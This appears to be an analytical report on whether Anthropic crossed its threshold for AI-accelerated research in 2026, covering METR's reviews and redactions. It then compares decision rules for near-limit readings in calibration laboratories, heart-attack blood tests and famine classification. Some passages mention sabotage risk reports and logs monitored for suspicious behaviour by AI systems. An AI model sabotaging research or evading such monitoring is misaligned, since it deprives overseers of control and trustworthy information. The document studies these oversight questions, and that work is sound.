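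The policy's example starts with a ninefold yearly gain, from three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Because AI progress multiplies from year to year, doubling its speed squares that gain to 81. A speed-up of *f* makes the yearly gain 9ᶠ, so a factor of 1.97 gives about 76 and a factor of 1.5 gives only 27.

The threshold covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which suits AI's current strengths and is easier to measure. Faster AI research could also lead very quickly to the other dangers the policy describes.

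### Earlier versions of the threshold

In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels. Models at the lower level could fully automate entry-level research work, and models at the higher level could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to explain in writing the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them.

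Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower level. But it had found it increasingly hard to rule out that this model and Opus 4.5 had reached that level, and doing so took judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". *wunan's shortform* quotes a critic who pointed out that Opus 4.5 had nearly saturated Anthropic's own tests of research skill. The staff who used AI most reported a median productivity gain of 2x. The critic suspected that this figure was inflated, and a reply cited METR research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

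Anthropic did not want to rely only on such judgements, so it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports addressed the same danger as the case Anthropic would have had to make at the lower level. Anthropic therefore did much of what that level required without having to decide whether a model had reached it.

When Anthropic replaced its levels with Risk Reports in February 2026, it kept a threshold for dramatic acceleration but described it unclearly. The new policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either twice the progress or twice the researcher productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. In May, when METR published its review of the first Risk Report's section on automated research, it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

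### Just under two in August

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to rud.is, it did so with less conviction than before, because the company's best tests of research tasks had become saturated. Anthropic relied instead on leading indicators, internal measures that should show research speeding up before new models' benchmark scores do.

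Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

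METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning.

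*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Two of Anthropic's own judgements support that view. It believed its estimate was probably too high, and it was fairly confident that faster progress in 2025 had come from causes other than AI. However, it thought AI had since become a key factor in keeping up the pace.

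Anthropic's policy doesn't cover a doubling that is plausible but unlikely. The link between the doubling and automation need only be plausible, but Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling itself. Under the rule that decided the Claude Opus 4 case, doubt about the doubling would have counted against Anthropic, because the company couldn't use an estimate of 1.97 to show that it was sufficiently far below two.

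### How METR measured the speed-up

METR published a broader study of Anthropic's progress up to October on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

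METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast these scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that the rate increased by a factor of 1.9.

METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7 in a recent system card.

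The 95% interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models belong in the comparison. METR also tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Its alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

The table applies each factor to the policy's ninefold example, to show how much the yearly gain depends on it.

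| Estimate | Factor | Yearly gain, if a normal year brings 9× |
|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | 76× |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 65× (27× to 470×) |
| The same index with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11× to 585× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 22× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | 81× (17× or 729×) |
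| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81× |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for these methods to detect. Even an interval a tenth as wide as METR's would include both numbers. A longer test can reduce the sampling error in a biology score, but it wouldn't help much here, because the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure it obtained with all developers' models. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The tests are also becoming saturated, so they may soon measure improvement less well.

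METR's study and Anthropic's policy use different baselines, so a factor of two in the study may not be a doubling under the policy. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledged may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If that rate were 12 points a year instead of 10 in the example above, Anthropic would need 24 points a year to meet the speed condition, and 19 or 20 would not be enough.

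METR was more confident about some of the causes, and ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Since the policy requires only that automation be a plausible and substantial cause, METR's evidence seems strong enough even if the 80% estimate is quite inaccurate.

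Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

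METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily check the result. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A model can get much better at tasks with a clear answer without improving as much at choosing which experiment to run.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

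Doubling AI progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model to explain why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Computing power provides part of each year's progress, and in the model it keeps growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must provide all of the acceleration. In the policy's example, computing power still triples in a year, so algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach a total gain of 81. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before.

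Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. Under these assumptions, Cotra calculates that making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires researchers who work four to nine times as fast.

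New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so they need even more help to maintain the faster pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of about 12 times. METR gave these polls little weight because staff had voted with emoji reactions and were judging their own productivity.

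The same model can turn other productivity estimates into rates of progress, if we ignore that new ideas get harder to find. If researchers worked 12 times as fast, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast, and if they worked four times as fast, it would be 1.5 times as fast. In April, Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was making the company's researchers only about 1.55 times as fast, which would have sped up progress by just 12%. A twofold gain in productivity might have met the threshold under the ambiguous wording that Anthropic had just clarified.

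Cotra concludes from METR's study and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The calculation shows what a doubling would require but can't confirm that one occurred, because the polls are too unreliable to check this. METR's doubts about the slow earlier period also apply to Cotra's conclusion.

### Met by the company but not by the model

Anthropic changed its position in a share prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions filed within 16 days, and the table lists them alongside Anthropic's other statements.

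| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on faster research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report | Acceleration below a factor of two |
| 1 September | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model's effect on research "in line with current trends" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might not notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
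| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

In the last version, Anthropic said it had based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

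The two November statements are consistent if they concern different conditions. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, so it did not meet the replacement condition. METR (2026) had tested an early version in September and also thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. The speed condition concerns a series of models, including unfinished ones. One model's test results can't show that progress has doubled, even if that model contributed to the increase.

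Anthropic had good reason to consider expectations as well as measurements. By the time faster progress shows up in a model's scores, the research behind that model is over. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November version that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. If it had waited for a clear doubling in its benchmark scores, the declaration would have come too late to serve as a warning.

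Expectations are much harder for outsiders to assess, however. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Anthropic could have given a range for the acceleration factor and a date by which it expected to reach that range, without revealing how its models work. Outsiders could then have compared the forecast with later results.

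Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The determination may have appeared first in the prospectus because investors may sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reacted more angrily to the system card and headed one section "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

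### What the determination required

Anthropic's policy ties some of its duties at this threshold to individual models, so a determination about the company's overall progress may not trigger them. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that the public can't assess its conclusions, at least one outside organisation must review the report. The reviewer receives a nearly complete version and publishes comments. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold" for automated research, and Anthropic has not named such a model.

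The policy can also be read more broadly, because its table of company plans lists outside review among the measures for this threshold, whichever condition Anthropic has met. But a footnote describes the table as only an overview of commitments made elsewhere, which supports the narrow reading. OpenAI's clause about long-range autonomy caused a similar dispute over whether one part of a table limited another. The difference has mattered less in Anthropic's case so far, because METR has already reviewed this part of both Risk Reports.

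Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Expecting such a model does not start the 30 days. It also does not clearly trigger Anthropic's promise to delay development, which applies when the company has a model above the threshold and is far enough ahead of competitors. The next full Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 in any case.

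Some of Anthropic's other plans for this threshold were already under way, including its ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April. It warned investors that it might lose track of parts of its own research as AI did more of it. Its main response to that danger is a plan to keep development logs and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. On 10 November, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

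The policy would be clearer if, once Anthropic determined that the speed condition was met, every model it uses for AI research counted as highly capable. Outside review would then apply without anyone having to decide which model caused the acceleration. Some of those models might contribute little, but Anthropic could cover them all in a single report.

### The pause in general releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a version of Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, to all users the day before it declared the threshold met. Three weeks later, it paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on 30 November.

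A pause in general releases applies to new public models, so it does not remove Fable 5.2. It goes beyond Anthropic's plans for the threshold, which don't include holding back releases. It can protect people from misuse of a new model, but it doesn't directly address the danger that the speed condition describes, because an unreleased model can still help build its successor. Brinsa warns that the delay between an advance inside a company and its public disclosure matters more as AI contributes more to research. Longer gaps between releases would make outsiders rely more on evaluators with access to internal models.

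Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for giving METR so much access but wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence. That would let legislators check the basis for the company's conclusions without giving the details to competitors.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down. He proposes legislation with embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning limits on AI developing its own successors. If legislators defined such a limit as a multiple of past progress, they would have to specify which earlier period to compare against, which models to include and how to treat a result like 1.97.

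## Rules for readings near a limit: calibration laboratories and heart attack tests

The gap between Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 and its threshold of 2 was too small to measure. Calibration laboratories, which check instruments such as scales and voltmeters, regularly get results this close to a limit, as do hospital doctors when a blood test for a heart attack comes back slightly raised. Both decide in advance what such a reading means. Laboratories often allow for error by moving the pass mark away from the limit, while heart specialists put unclear results in a separate category and test again.

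### Choosing the rule before the measurement

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. When a customer asks whether an item meets a specification, the laboratory must apply a decision rule, which the standard defines as "a rule that describes how measurement uncertainty will be accounted for" in the verdict. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, explains how to choose one.

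The laboratory and the customer must agree on the rule before the work starts, unless a law or the specification already sets one. The laboratory must also document the risk of a wrong verdict under the rule, and must normally name the rule in its report. ILAC points out that the same reading can pass under one rule and fail under a stricter one. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the reading is therefore choosing the verdict, as a committee would be if it weighted Astra's biology tests after seeing the scores.

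Laboratories also know which text to follow if people interpret the requirements differently. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, treats the standard as authoritative and ILAC's document as guidance in *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023). A similar ranking of OpenAI's two lists of tiers would help when the same model gets a different rating under each.

### A limit of 100

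Suppose a factory's waste water may contain at most 100 micrograms of a pollutant per litre. The laboratory's measurements have a standard uncertainty of 2, which means they typically miss the true value by about that much. Doubling this gives an expanded uncertainty, *U*, of 4. If a sample reads 97, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that the true value is between 93 and 101, so the sample is probably within the limit but may be over it.

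OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide by a joint committee of international measurement bodies, shows how to calculate the probability that the sample is within the limit. If errors follow a bell curve and the laboratory knows nothing else about the water, this probability is Φ((100 − *y*)/2), where *y* is the reading and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its average. For a reading of 97, this is Φ(1.5), or 93%, which leaves a 7% chance that the water contains too much pollutant. That chance rises to 16% for a reading of 98 and 50% for a reading of 100.

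The simplest decision rule, simple acceptance, passes every reading up to the limit. A stricter rule adds a guard band, a strip beside the limit in which a reading doesn't count as a clear pass. With a guard band as wide as *U*, the sample has to read 96 or less to pass. The table applies ILAC's main options to the example and gives the risks for the worst case, a reading at the pass mark.

| Rule | Highest reading that passes | Risk that a passed sample is over the limit | Risk that a failed sample is within the limit |
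|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 100 | Up to 50% | Up to 50% |
| Guard band of 0.83 *U* | 96.7 | Up to 5% | Up to 95% |
| Guard band of *U* | 96 | Up to 2.3% | Up to 97.7% |
| Guard band of 1.5 *U* | 94 | Up to 0.1% | Up to 99.9% |
| Guard band of *U* on the far side of the limit | 104 | Up to 97.7% | Up to 2.3% |

A sample that reads 97 passes under simple acceptance and fails under the next three rules. A guard band of *U* stops more water that is over the limit, but it also fails more of the factory's legal water. Water with a true value of 98 is legal and would pass 84% of the time under simple acceptance, but only 16% of the time with the guard band. The guard band would also cut the pass rate for water with a true value of 102, which is over the limit, from 16% to about 0.1%.

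A laboratory can also use four verdicts instead of two. In the example, a reading up to 96 is a pass, one between 96 and 100 is a conditional pass, one between 100 and 104 is a conditional fail, and anything higher is a fail. The customer still has to decide what to do with a conditional pass, but knows that the result is uncertain.

Several of the AI results would have been conditional passes, if "pass" means that a model or company is below a threshold. With a guard band of two standard errors, GPT-6 Astra would have needed 44.4% or less on ProtocolQA for a clear pass, and it scored 45.37%. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's acceleration was also too close to the limit of 2 for a clear pass. Under a four-verdict rule, Anthropic would have had to tell the public that its result was inside the guard band, not only that the factor was less than two.

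### Who bears the doubt

Measurement specialists call the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For a given measuring method, moving the pass mark to reduce one risk increases the other. The joint committee therefore calls choices of limits "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

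In the committee's example, police enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h with a radar that has a standard uncertainty of 2%. They want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket, so they wait for a reading of about 107 km/h. A guard band beyond the limit suits cases like this one, where someone wants clear evidence before acting against a person.

A guard band inside the limit protects the buyer. The committee describes a factory in which 10 of every 100 resistors are out of specification. With a narrow guard band, inspectors accept 84, only one of which is bad, and reject 16, seven of which are fine. The manufacturer accepts that waste because the guard band reduces the share of bad resistors in its shipments from 10% to about 1%.

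The resistor example also shows that the risk of a mistake depends on how often the factory makes items near the limit. If it rarely does, its inspectors will rarely make a mistake, even with a poor instrument. AI developers can't count on this, because they keep improving their models, and models that approach a threshold gradually will be close to it for some time.

Anthropic's 2025 policy worked like a guard band inside the limit, because doubt counted against the company. OpenAI allows no margin when it compares a score with an indicative threshold, as in simple acceptance.

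ILAC reasons that the customer takes the risk of a wrong verdict because the customer chooses the rule. That is fair if the customer is a company using the instrument itself. An AI developer typically writes the rule, runs many of the tests and decides what the results mean, but a wrong pass would mostly harm people who never agreed to any of this. A regulator could choose the rule on behalf of those people, as regulators sometimes do in other fields.

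ILAC gives two examples of rules for readings near a limit. The World Anti-Doping Agency sets a fixed guard band for each substance it limits, and every laboratory has to use it, however precise its equipment is. For tests of some weighing instruments, the rules instead cap the uncertainty at a third of the error allowed in the instrument. An AI regulator could similarly bar developers from clearing a model with a test whose margin of error was too wide. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 might not have qualified, because its groups were small.

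### Three answers from one blood test

Doctors have to decide within hours whether a patient is having a heart attack, and wrongly ruling one out can be fatal. Most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain are not having one. Some heart attacks show up clearly on an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and need treatment at once. To find the others, doctors measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. High-sensitivity tests also detect troponin in many healthy people, so its presence alone is not enough for a diagnosis.

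*2023 ESC Guidelines for the management of acute coronary syndromes* (Byrne, Rossello and colleagues, 2023) sets out the European Society of Cardiology's (ESC) method. Staff take blood when the patient arrives and again an hour later, then sort the patient into one of three groups. The cut-offs below are for Roche's troponin T test, in nanograms per litre.

| Group | Result | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
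| Rule out | Below 5 on arrival, if the pain began more than three hours earlier; or below 12 on arrival with a change of less than 3 in the next hour | Look for another cause; many patients can go home |
| Observe | Anything that fits neither of the other groups | A third blood test at three hours, sometimes with an ultrasound scan of the heart |
| Rule in | 52 or more on arrival, or a rise of 5 or more in the next hour | Usually admission and an examination of the heart's arteries |

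A patient whose troponin rises from 20 to 22 is in the observe group. If it rises from 20 to 26, the patient is in the rule-in group, although both readings are well below 52. The second test adds information because troponin rises quickly during a heart attack, whereas in someone with long-standing heart or kidney disease it may be raised but hardly change.

The ESC chose the rule-out cut-offs to meet a stricter standard than the rule-in cut-offs. At least 99% of the patients in the rule-out group must not be having a heart attack, and the method must catch at least 99% of all patients who are having one. In the rule-in group, only 70% need to be having one. Sending home someone with a heart attack could be fatal, while admitting someone without one mostly leads to further tests, which many of these patients need anyway for other heart problems.

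Cut-offs differ between manufacturers, and even between tests from the same manufacturer. One Siemens test rules a patient in at 120 and another at 160. Hospitals may use the method only with tests that researchers have validated for it.

Doctors also have to consider the patient's symptoms and electrocardiogram along with the troponin results. They have to keep testing if they still strongly suspect a heart attack, because troponin rises late in about 1% of cases. If the pain began very recently, they should consider a third test even when the first two suggest ruling out a heart attack.

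### The patients in the middle

A hospital that adopts the method gets no immediate answer for roughly a fifth to two-fifths of its patients, who fall into the observe group. *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone* reports 961 of 4,413 patients (22%) in this group, and *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms for myocardial infarction* reports 40% of 407. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction*, a commentary on a pooled analysis, gives a range of 22.4% to 37.1% across studies.

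After further tests, doctors diagnosed a heart attack in only about 69 of the 961 patients (7.2%), but 49 of the 961 died within a year. In the pooled analysis, 8.1% of the observe group died or had serious heart problems within a year, but only 0.7% did in the first 30 days. The one-year figure was 10% for the rule-in group and 0.8% for the rule-out group. The patients who died in the study of 961 were older and more often had other heart and circulatory disease, which suggests that a middling troponin level is often a sign of generally poor health.

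Critics argue that the method does too little for these people. *Development and Internal Validation of a Practical Model to Identify Observe Patients* notes that their chance of surviving a year is about the same as in the rule-in group, yet deciding how to treat them "remains challenging" and depends on the doctor's suspicion in each case. Hospitals admitted about half of the 961 patients and sent the rest home. Their judgement was better than chance, but they still sent home about 11 of the 49 patients who died within the year (22%), compared with 50% of those who survived.

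The ESC now gives more guidance on patients in the group who were tested with Roche's product. Researchers have validated two further cut-offs to guide the next decision, a level below 15 at three hours and a change of less than 4 since arrival. Equivalent cut-offs for other tests were still in development when the guideline came out in 2023.

The evidence for the rule-out group is much stronger. In the study of 407 people, the method ruled out 186, and none of them had the main type of heart attack, which is caused by a clot in a diseased artery. That result alone is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.6%, but larger studies have found that more than 99% of ruled-out patients are not having a heart attack. The method did worse than intended at ruling people in. Only 26 of the 58 people it ruled in (45%) had a heart attack of the main type or died of heart disease.

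Error rates from one hospital may not hold in another, because they depend partly on how common heart attacks are among the patients. Across the studies in the pooled analysis, the share of patients with a heart attack ranged from 2% to 32%. *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome* reports that most of the large validation studies took place in Europe and Australasia, although American guidelines have also adopted the method.

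Universität Basel's *PRESC1SE-MI* (2026) describes a later, much larger trial of the method in everyday use, with 62,577 patients at 19 hospitals in ten countries. Repeating the blood test after one hour was as safe as waiting three, but patients did not leave the emergency department any sooner. Redacción Médica's *Medir antes la troponina no mueve al paciente* (2026) concludes that a faster method can't shorten the stay if something else causes the delay. AI developers could face the same problem, because quicker tests will not protect anyone if the safeguards aren't ready when the results arrive.

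### What AI developers could adopt

Anthropic already had something like an observe group in 2025, for models that scored between its rule-out and rule-in cut-offs on two virology tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 was in that range on both, but Anthropic released it with ordinary safeguards before doing the further evaluation it planned.

A hospital's rule for the middle group specifies the next test and when to do it, and the patient normally stays under observation until then. For a model with unclear results, a developer could similarly commit to a named follow-up test, a deadline, and the stricter safeguards until the result is in. Google did part of this with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but without a deadline.

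Developers could also copy the ESC's two standards of proof, requiring very strong evidence to rule out a dangerous ability and much weaker evidence to apply safeguards. Many of the models they treated as dangerous would then turn out to be harmless, as happens with patients in the rule-in group. Such false alarms are easier to justify when the safeguard is a filter that rarely affects ordinary users than when it is a halt to development.

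The size of a guard band is harder for AI developers to copy. The laboratory's formula covers random error and assumes staff have already corrected for every significant systematic error they know about. AI developers can't correct for weak elicitation, because nobody knows how much ability the testers missed. A buffer like the one below Google's critical levels also has to allow for progress between tests, which a laboratory checking a water sample can ignore.

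Laboratories also have the advantage of measuring one property with a definite true value, such as the amount of pollutant in a litre of water. "Meaningful" help to a novice is not that kind of quantity, and a guard band can't correct a cut-off set in the wrong place.

Retesting is also less useful for AI models. A patient's troponin level changes within an hour during a heart attack, so a second reading provides information the first could not. A finished model stays the same, so running the same questions again only reduces the effect of luck. Learning more usually requires a harder test, which may take as long as the laboratory trial with novices.

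Above all, doctors can eventually check whether a troponin result was right by following patients for months and counting the heart attacks they missed. Even this check depends on how a heart attack is defined, and *Une définition simplifiée de l'infarctus du myocarde* (Guignot, 2026) reports that four heart associations have just replaced the seven categories of heart attack with three. Researchers may have to recalculate some error rates, but they have tens of thousands of cases to work with.

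AI developers have assessed far fewer models, and when the risk is weapons, they can't wait to see which models cause a disaster. If a model with strict safeguards causes no harm, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. Ratings are easier to check in cybersecurity, because an attack on a test network either works or fails. Three months after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the AI Security Institute tested it on a well-protected network, and the result supported the rating. Developers could collect such results for every model they classify, including those they place below a threshold, and begin to estimate how often their tests are wrong.

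## Rules for mixed evidence and new categories: famine classification and aircraft certification

A guard band helps when a single reading falls near a limit, but not when several indicators disagree, when one is missing, or when nobody has set a limit for the danger in question. Famine analysts and aviation regulators have rules for these situations. The analysts often have to classify places that war has closed to survey teams, and the regulators have to judge kinds of aircraft that nobody foresaw when the standards were written.

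### Three thresholds for famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale of hunger maintained by 15 organisations, including UN agencies, charities and regional bodies. An area in Phase 5 is in famine. The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) sets three thresholds for famine, and an area must reach all of them. At least 20% of households must have an extreme lack of food. At least 30% of children under five must be acutely malnourished, judged by their weight relative to their height. At least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease together.

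The manual has a rule for death rates just below the threshold of two per 10,000 people a day. If the 95% interval around the rate includes the threshold, analysts can use the death rate among young children instead, and at least four deaths per 10,000 children a day is enough.

Indicators of the same outcome may disagree. In the manual's worked example, answers to questions about hunger put 18% of households in Phase 5, but answers about desperate measures, such as selling their last assets, put none there. The analysts conclude that few households report such measures because they have nothing left to sell. They settle on 5% of households in Phase 5 and another 20% in Phase 4. An area's phase depends on its worst-off fifth, so they classify the area as Phase 4.

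This method relies on judgement, so another team might have chosen 3% or 10%. But analysts have to score the reliability of each piece of evidence and write down why they discounted any that contradicted their conclusion. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for discounting GPT-6 Astra's low score on one of its four biology tests.

### Labels for the strength of the evidence

The IPC assesses the severity of conditions separately from the quality of the evidence. Under the manual, a finding of famine normally needs reliable direct evidence on all three outcomes, plus four supporting pieces of evidence. If analysts can't meet that standard, they can use a second label, "Famine Likely", which needs evidence of at least moderate reliability on two outcomes, plus the four supporting pieces. The previous edition of the manual introduced this label, as the World Food Programme's *New guidelines enhance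 food insecurity and malnutrition analysis* describes.

More recent documents use the terms famine with "solid evidence" and famine with "reasonable evidence". The IPC (2025) requires two things for the weaker label: clear evidence that an area has reached two of the three thresholds, and a judgment by analysts, based on the wider evidence, that it has probably reached the third. The World Peace Foundation (2025) lists Pibor, in South Sudan, as an earlier case from December 2020.

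Both labels use the same thresholds, and for both the manual's message to decision-makers is "immediate action required". The message for the weaker label also includes an urgent call for more data. A government or donor therefore has no reason to wait for the stronger label before sending food. If there is too little evidence for any classification, analysts colour the area grey on the map so that readers don't mistake missing data for good news.

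### The review committee

Analysts can't publish a famine finding under either label until the Famine Review Committee has examined it. The committee consists of four to six independent experts who took no part in the original analysis. The IPC's central office or any partner organisation can also call on it if analysts can't agree whether an area is in famine. Before the committee's review, a separate team checks whether the analysts followed the rules. According to FEWS NET (2024), a famine early-warning service, a review usually takes two to three weeks, after which the committee's report becomes public.

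Governments often lead the original analysis, and some have reason to delay it. CNBC Africa reports that under a newer rule, the IPC's own experts take over within two weeks if evidence points to famine and a government interferes or stalls.

The committee is independent of the analysts but less so of the IPC, whose central office activates it, chairs it and provides its staff.

### Gaza, August 2025

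On 22 August 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. This was the committee's fifth review of the Gaza Strip since December 2023 and the first in which it found famine there. The table comes from the committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) and covers 1 July to 15 August.

| Governorate | Households reporting very severe hunger (threshold 20%) | Malnourished children, by arm measurement (threshold 15%) | Death rate | Finding |
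|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 36% | Above 15% | Inferred to be above the threshold | Famine with reasonable evidence |
| Deir al-Balah | 33% | 9% | Judged to be below | Phase 4 |
| Khan Younis | 22% | Below 15% | Judged to be below | Phase 4 |
| North Gaza | 28% | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | None |

The hunger figures came from telephone interviews with about 1,000 households, roughly half of them in Gaza Governorate. A second survey included some of the same questions.

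Nobody had been able to survey a random sample of children, so the committee used upper-arm measurements that aid workers had taken at clinics and feeding programmes. Arm measurements usually give a lower malnutrition rate than weight and height do, so the IPC uses a cut-off of 15% for them instead of 30%. A result above 15% can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5, and analysts need other evidence to decide which. In Gaza Governorate, the share of malnourished children was doubling about every four weeks.

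The original analysts could not reach a conclusion on deaths. No survey covered the six weeks in question, so the committee inferred that the death rate had passed the threshold. It reasoned that malnutrition was rising exponentially, hospitals and water systems had collapsed, and official counts missed people who died at home or from another condition that malnutrition had made fatal.

In Deir al-Balah, a third of households reported very severe hunger, but child malnutrition was well below the famine threshold. The IPC's rules already required an area to reach all three famine thresholds, so the committee did not have to decide which indicator mattered more. However, it projected that Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis would be in famine by the end of September.

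The committee thought conditions in North Gaza were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse. But the telephone survey had reached only 94 households there, so the committee left the area unclassified and called for a full assessment.

### Israel's objections and the IPC's replies

Israel rejected the finding the same day. L'Orient Today's *Israel rejects IPC report, says 'no famine in Gaza'* (2025) quotes Israel's foreign ministry as calling the findings "Hamas lies laundered through organisations with vested interests". More specific objections followed over the next few weeks.

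The first criticism concerned the 15% cut-off. BBC News reported that the ministry accused the IPC of having "twisted its own rules". This charge is wrong, because the cut-off was already in the 2021 manual, although only for the weaker famine label. The committee had also applied it in every Gaza review since March 2024, when it first had arm measurements. It had never placed child malnutrition there in Phase 5 before August 2025.

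A stronger objection is that 15% may not have been the right equivalent for Gaza. Israel argued that the IPC ignored differences between regions by relying on precedents from Sudan and South Sudan, according to Israel National News. The IPC Famine Review Committee replied in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (December 2025) that it had used nine surveys from the Middle East. In these, measuring weight and height found 1.9 times as much malnutrition as measuring arms. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives 15.8%, which is close to the cut-off. But none of the surveys came from Gaza, and if the true ratio there was 1.5, the equivalent would have been 20%.

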